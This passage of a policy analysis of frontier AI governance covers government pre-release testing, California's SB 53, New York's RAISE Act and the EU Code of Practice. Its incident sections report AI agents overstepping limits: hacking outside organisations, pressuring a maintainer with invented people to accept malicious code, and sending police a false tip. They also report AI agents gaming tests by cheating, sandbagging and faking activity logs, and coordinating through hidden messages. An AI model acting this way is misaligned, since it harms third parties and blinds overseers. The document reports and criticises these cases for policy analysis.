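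These simulated networks are easier targets than those of well-run companies because no defenders respond to an attack and setting off an alarm carries no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but would not say whether it could break into a well-defended one.

AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and days before Moonshot planned to let people download it. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The comparison is preliminary, and the testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see that difference. Kimi K3's own safeguards did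 not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3 also took over the whole of The Last Ones once. It was released about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do this. AISI found more generally that leading open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Defenders who get a closed model early therefore have perhaps half a year to fix vulnerabilities before a similar tool is free to download. If they had to wait for a month of government access to end first, they would lose a noticeable part of that time.

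Tests on biology have found large effects too. AISI asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who used only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with frontier models would have been about 34%, not 47%. A workable plan is only part of what a weapon would require.

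To assess the risk of loss of control, AISI tests abilities that a model would need to evade supervision. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests, in which they try to copy themselves to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. By then, AISI had not seen any model attempt this spontaneously. It found clearer evidence of unwanted behaviour in 2026, through an accident in its own laboratory.

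### When the test itself goes wrong

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had disabled the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

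One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced two of the actions, and runs of Mythos 5 produced the other 17. By that count, about one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, since one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so the gap doesn't establish that Anthropic's model is that much more dangerous. AISI had also set up some runs badly, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

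AISI deserves some credit for disclosing the incident and for stopping all the runs within an hour of its first alert. But the agents had been acting for three days by then, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. The institute has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Testing more dangerous models could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so governments that do it will need secure laboratories as well as well-designed tests.

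### What a test can miss

Testers have a few weeks and a fixed budget to find the most a model can do, while attackers may spend years on the same problem. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A poor result may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too soon.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, examined GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that the model mentioned in 16% of samples that someone might be evaluating its alignment. Forkast reported a figure of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lower figure may not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises tests less often. In one AISI experiment, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name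 and the identity of a person running the experiment. AISI has also found that models can deliberately underperform when a user tells them to. A dangerous model that did this unprompted could pass a safety test.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. CAISI found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used the internet to find answers to hacking puzzles. AISI later found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it, and that asking the models did not reliably reveal it. Testers can correct for cheating by reading the record of what a model did, but the records are long, and a 30-day test leaves little time to read them.

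A more basic problem is timing, because by the time a model is nearly ready for release, its developer may have been using it for months to write code and do research. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the escape that led OpenAI to halt training in September. The order lets developers approach the government about models still in development, but officials then encouraged companies to send nearly finished ones. They had good reason, since a test of an early version may reveal little about the final product. But testing so late means that the framework, as Axios describes it, does least to address loss of control during development and AI that speeds up AI research.

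A model can also become more capable after it passes testing. Outside programmers build better scaffolds for it, and in late 2024 the best of these raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40% compared with a simple scaffold. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version under the same name. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May could complete a network that the April version could not. Testers would need to test the model again after each major change, and the order does not provide for that.

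### Whether a month's delay is worth it

The hypothetical release from the discussion of externalities can show how good a test must be. It brings the developer $0.5 billion and users $1 billion, with a 1% chance of $200 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. Suppose a 30-day test catches 30% of the danger instead of half, and the delay again costs a quarter of the gains.

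| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $0.06 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $0.125 billion | $0.375 billion |
| Net result | −$0.065 billion | +$0.225 billion |

Society still gains from the test, but the developer would still decline it. The delay is worth it for society if the test catches at least 18.75% of the danger, because that share of the $2 billion expected harm equals the $0.375 billion cost. The developer would volunteer only if the test caught at least 62.5%.

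The calculation assumes that the developer can remove any danger a tester finds without further cost or delay. It also assumes that rivals do not release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, and that testing costs the government nothing and causes no accidents. All of these assumptions make the test look better. Nobody has measured what share of the danger a real test catches, so the 30% figure is only an illustration.

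Even after a successful test, this release would leave society $0.275 billion worse off than no release. The test would have to catch more than 43.75% of the danger for releasing the model to be the better choice. Testing therefore reduces the conflict between profit and safety, but removes it only if someone can also stop the release.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the model was to begin with. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, even a perfect test would save only $0.2 billion, which would not justify the delay. A test that catches 30% is worth the delay only when the chance is above 0.625%. This is a good argument for screening models quickly and keeping the long test for those above a threshold, as the order does.

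A shorter delay also changes the developer's decision. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late. If the cost of delay is proportional to its length, 13 days would cost the developer in the example about $54 million, slightly less than the $60 million it would save if the test still caught 30% of the danger, so it would volunteer. A hurried test may well catch less, but testers can start while the developer is still preparing its launch, and the test may then cause no delay. This probably helps explain why five large developers agreed to testing that, by the simple calculation, they should have refused.

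### One agency and a secret standard

The administration argues that the order can protect the country without burdening the industry. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts Biden's "top-down" approach with "working hand-in-hand" with industry. Much of that work is secret, and some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A model can learn the answers to a published test in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra. Publishing detailed attack tasks could also teach criminals which methods work, or reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks for similar reasons, but it publishes the scores.

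The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert could notice. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have staff who already work on classified projects, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would examine. The government would still make the final decision.

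This would add some delay, but it answers the strongest argument for secrecy, because the test questions would stay classified. But these centres depend on contracts with the defence department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the AI companies. They would be more likely to catch a technical mistake than to challenge a decision that the department badly wanted.

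The arguments for hiding test questions do not justify hiding the rules. Publishing the timetable, the agency responsible for each decision and the appeals process would not help companies train models to pass the tests, nor would it help criminals. Secrecy harms smaller developers considerably, because they cannot prepare for a review they know nothing about. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, said the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained in the same article that the framework cannot work if only the companies know what is in it.

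The choice of trusted partners matters most here, because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a powerful model two months before its competitors can repair its systems sooner, and may also find ways to take their customers. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress points out that the government could secretly give one political party a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that it has done so. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software. NIST could publish such criteria without revealing any test questions.

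## Duties to report and disclose

Officials who test a model before release see it for a few weeks, usually when it is almost finished. A reporting duty can start earlier and last as long as people use the model. It requires a developer to tell the government or the public certain facts but doesn't forbid or delay a release, so it usually costs much less than a month of testing. It reduces harm only if someone acts on the information, such as a customer who changes supplier or another developer who fixes the same fault.

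Many developers publish safety information voluntarily, but a company that does so can lose business to one that doesn't. If a developer admits that its agents broke into another company's computers and its rival says nothing, customers may decide that the rival is safer, even if the rival has had more accidents. Requiring every developer to disclose such incidents removes much of this disadvantage.

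### Four kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | Problem it addresses | Secret it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to government that a company is training a model | Officials learn of a powerful model only when it is nearly finished | The size and timing of the next product |
| Published safety policies and test results | Outsiders cannot check a company's claims about safety | A model's weak points and how its safeguards work |
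| Incident reports | Other developers repeat the mistake, and victims may not know who harmed them | Security flaws and training methods |
| Protected reports by employees | Managers hide a danger from everyone outside | Almost anything the employee has seen |

Some of these secrets matter for longer than others. A launch date is secret only until launch day, and a company can describe a security flaw fairly safely once everyone has fixed it. A training method that rivals haven't discovered may stay valuable for years. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by sending the most sensitive reports to officials in confidence and giving the public a summary, so the public has to trust that officials read and understand the reports.

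### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first American duty to tell the government about a frontier model in training. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about what industry can produce. Biden used the power to collect information. Any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to keep the government informed of:

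- its training plans, and how it protected the training from theft and tampering;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take less than twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, so officials could learn who was able to train a frontier model before anyone started.

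Critics argued that a law about defence production was a poor basis for supervising a largely civilian industry. The objection has some merit, because Congress wrote the act to find out whether factories could supply the armed forces, not whether their products were safe. But a government that expects to use AI in war has an ordinary defence reason to ask who is building it and whether a foreign spy could steal it.

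In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Developers could still share test results with the government voluntarily, but they no longer had to report training plans, the security of their weights or new clusters. Trump's voluntary arrangement of June 2026 did not restore these duties.

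### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the act, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

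The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user.

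| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | By the time of release |
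| Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering it |
| Alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovering the risk |

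The duty to follow a published framework gives the state something to enforce, but the company still writes the framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain their approach. In February 2026, for example, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, the law required it to publish the new text and a justification but did not stop the change. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since a company that promises a specific test can now face a penalty for skipping it.

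The confidential summaries cover the months of internal use that pre-release testing mostly misses. Companies send them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats the law's wording on the three-month schedule. The office receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, so it is poorly placed to notice a danger the company has overlooked.

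A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It doesn't need prior approval. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The original should therefore still exist if the state later sues over a misleading document.

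### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not count if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

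Only SB 53's deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the law would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, by which time a warning would be of little use to the people it should protect.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its latest quarterly rate. A company would probably worry more about publicity from a lawsuit, especially just before selling shares. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller companies must report incidents but face no fine under it if they don't. Large developers can also be fined for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was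 reasonable and made in good faith.

### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people who know that a published report is false, but they have a lot to lose by saying so. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised it.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but does not have to be right. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports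 to directors and senior officers every quarter. They do not have to give a report to a director or officer accused in it.

If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees, who rarely have a document that gives the real reason.

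The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains models and notices falsified logs may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" goes a little too far, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. But those employees have much weaker protection when they report a danger that breaks no rule, and there are many such dangers because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly.

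### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with that of California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to use much of the California text but keep several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier on large frontier developers, as in California.

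| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main authority | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Department of Financial Services makes rules and enforces them |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* sets out the difference in deadlines, which is smaller than it looks. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that, under the version agreed in December, the 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred. A company could therefore spend a week deciding whether an event counted and still report on time. Berman and Oberfield also noted that a company could limit its liability by saying in the report which parts of an incident were under its control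 and which were due to others.

New York's choice of regulator may matter more than the deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial regulator's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The department already supervises banks and insurers, which must report cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours, so it has experience handling confidential reports from reluctant companies. It may also be able to clarify a duty without a new statute, unless federal law overrides the state's.

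### Enforcement so far

Public reports up to early December 2026 show no penalty under SB 53. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's policy meant, and a state that wants to enforce a company's promises will often have to settle the same kind of disagreement with the company first.

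No official figures exist yet. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both summaries will combine the reports and leave out names. California also exempts the original reports from its public records law, so companies may have filed reports that the public has not heard about. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might guess which company a detailed summary describes, so officials may leave out the most useful details. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

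### Three incidents that no report had to cover

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted against outside organisations without permission. Three cases show what existing duties cover. In the table, "by" before a date means the developer had told someone else about the incident by then, so it must have known, though it may have known earlier.

| Incident | Happened | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
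| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By September | September |
| Anthropic's Claude sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | 9 October |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to find information that would help them cheat on a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them, according to Fortune (2026). About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, as Mission Local reports from an investigation by METR. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026).

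SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right on three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident, because nobody died or was injured and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage.

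The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving the developer who monitors them, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A large group of agents secretly cooperating to attack an outside company seems like reasonable evidence of that risk, but a lawyer for OpenAI could point out that they did it only to get the answers to a test. If the clause doesn't cover this case, it is hard to think of a near miss that it clearly would cover.

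The Medicare case is further from the reporting threshold. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal for health statistics, which held totals for spending and drug subsidies but no personal information. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed the incident after a call with Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September, at least ten weeks after the event. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, so it did not require a report here. Nor did SB 53, because nobody was injured and there was too little damage.

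In the third case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". SB 53 may not apply to a model this small, and misleading the police is not among the crimes it lists. The tip did little harm, but a believable one could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

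Companies disclosed all three incidents without a clear legal duty, which is some evidence that voluntary disclosure works. But OpenAI probably could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret for long, because the victim could have announced it. Google's conduct is more worrying. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, and ABC News reports that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

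### A wider duty

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm by doing so, even if no such harm had yet occurred. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

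Legislators had a reason to keep the definition narrow. Agents constantly make small mistakes, and an office that received thousands of reports about misread instructions could miss a serious one. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without authorisation, whatever the damage. That would cover Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Google's three victims, and developers could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It would probably not cover the police tip, because anyone can fill in a public form.

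Shorter deadlines would achieve less. The 15 days in SB 53 begin when the developer discovers the incident, so they would not have begun for the police tip until Anthropic noticed it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had been running a breakout for months before they attacked Hugging Face. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and has fewer to report, so a reporting duty alone rewards poor monitoring. It works much better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep records that the agents cannot alter.

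Aviation offers one way to get companies to report near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI developers might report more under a similar arrangement, though a regulator that excused every reported incident would give them less reason to prevent incidents.

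Britain has not settled these questions either. In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

It is harder to decide how much a company should disclose about research that is going well than about an incident that has already happened. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It based this estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks, on internal data that Anthropic let it examine between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence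 the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The remaining evidence supports only a loose conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, but that other assumptions about task difficulty gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence, some of which it could not publish, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in its own words.

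Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's research. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

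Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it would probably not violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But it omitted the company's doubt about that estimate, which left readers more confident than the company was. Rivals would have learned almost nothing about how to train a better model if Anthropic had published that doubt, so the omission is harder to defend than the redactions in METR's assessment.

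Anthropic does not always redact outside reviews. It had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that redacted material had not been important to its conclusions except where noted. The heavy redactions came when the subject was the speed of Anthropic's research, which is also what its rivals would most like to understand.

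That pattern fits a company protecting its lead, but also one worried about safety. If the hidden evidence includes methods that make research faster, publishing it would help every developer speed up and leave the public even less time to prepare. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for withholding information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A single redaction can serve both purposes, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the redaction alone. They could learn more if the company separated its methods from its measurements. The safety argument for withholding methods is much stronger, because methods would help a rival catch up, while measurements mainly show how far ahead the company is.

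Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing the commercial sensitivity of the material and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

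Byrne's request addresses most of Anthropic's argument, because rivals learn nothing from a document that only a committee has read. The document could still leak, and that risk grows with the number of readers. Members of Parliament are also not specialists in AI training. Britain's AI Security Institute already handles unreleased models and employs people who could judge the evidence, so it could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Without a legal duty to disclose, Anthropic would still have to agree.

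## Technical standards and outside auditors

Most of what AI developers disclose is hard for non-experts to judge. Readers of a published test result can rarely tell whether the test was good, or whether the company then followed its own policy. A member of Parliament who obtained METR's full assessment of Anthropic would still need an expert to say whether the evidence supported it. Standards give readers something to compare a developer with, and outside auditors can make the comparison.

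### How the pieces fit together

A standard sets out good practice, such as how to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. An evaluation runs a test on a model. An audit examines the company rather than the model, checking that staff ran the test properly, reported all the results and followed company policy. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a particular use of a model is low enough to accept.

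Suppose a standard calls for a trial in which volunteers without scientific training plan how to acquire a biological weapon, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. Those with the model succeed twice as often. An auditor confirms that the developer switched off the model's filters for the trial and didn't leave out volunteers who did unusually well. These findings aren't enough to decide whether the developer should release the model. In its safety case, the developer might argue that the remaining risk is small because its filters stop 99% of such requests and it bans users who keep trying. A critic can then challenge a particular step in this argument, for instance by showing that the filters fail in another language.

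Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator argues that its platform is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument. This approach suits industries, including frontier AI, in which companies know far more about their equipment than any inspector does.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls are strong enough to stop it. Failing those, the developer could argue that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest of these to test, but it becomes harder to claim as models improve. OpenAI can no longer claim it about cyberattacks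 for GPT-6 Astra, which has crossed the company's own critical threshold.

### How a vague duty becomes checkable

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk, which roughly means a danger from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. The duty is so broad that an official who tried to fine a company for breaking it would face a long argument about what it meant. The EU therefore added a Code of Practice, which turns the duties into commitments and divides each commitment into measures.

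Commitment 8 shows how this works. The Act does not specify who within a company must manage systemic risk, but the Code requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns that measure into a detailed checklist, drawing on other safety-critical industries. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) An official can now ask who holds each responsibility and what staff, money and computing power they have, but the answers will not show whether those people are competent or whether the chief executive listens to them.

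Following a standard can also protect a company from penalties. A safe harbour gives the most protection, because it rules out penalties for any company that complied. A presumption of conformity is weaker, because the regulator assumes that the company obeyed the law but can still prove otherwise. The AI Act offers this presumption to companies that meet a formal European standard. No such standard existed for frontier models when the duties began in August 2025, so for now companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Under any of these arrangements, a company that follows a weak standard can avoid penalties even if its models put the public at risk.

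### What the AI Act requires

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A computing cluster large enough to trigger President Biden's reporting rule could perform that many operations in little more than a day. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing one even if it is below the threshold.

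The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can send an alert that allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model or designate it as posing systemic risk.

A developer whose model has systemic risk must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
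- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. Put together, they require a company to do the following:

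1. **Write a safety framework** and give the AI Office a copy.
2. **Identify the risks.** The company must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation of people.
3. **Analyse each risk.** It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keeps gathering evidence after release.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It sets measurable levels of risk in advance, with a margin for error, and goes ahead only if the model stays within them.
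5. **Add safeguards** against misuse, misbehaviour and theft of the weights.
6. **Report on the model.** It tells the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.
7. **Allocate responsibility** for risk inside the company.
8. **Report serious incidents.** Depending on the harm, the first report is due within two to 15 days.
9. **Keep records** and publish summaries where others need them to reduce risk.

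The sixth step comes close to a safety case, because the company must give its reasons and say what would undermine them. The fourth step has the same weakness as California's law, since each company chooses its own risk levels. But the AI Office can challenge a level that is too lenient, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, not the company's policy.

The Code's incident rules also cover more than California's. They require developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but Californian officials concluded that their law did not require a report.

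Companies must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception was realistic in 2025, when there were few evaluators to hire. It also gives companies a reason not to search hard, although a company that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

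METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the requirements of the European Code and California's SB 53 in a single document that a developer could adapt, so complying with both need not take twice as much work.

### Who signed, and what they gained

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, are not on the list.

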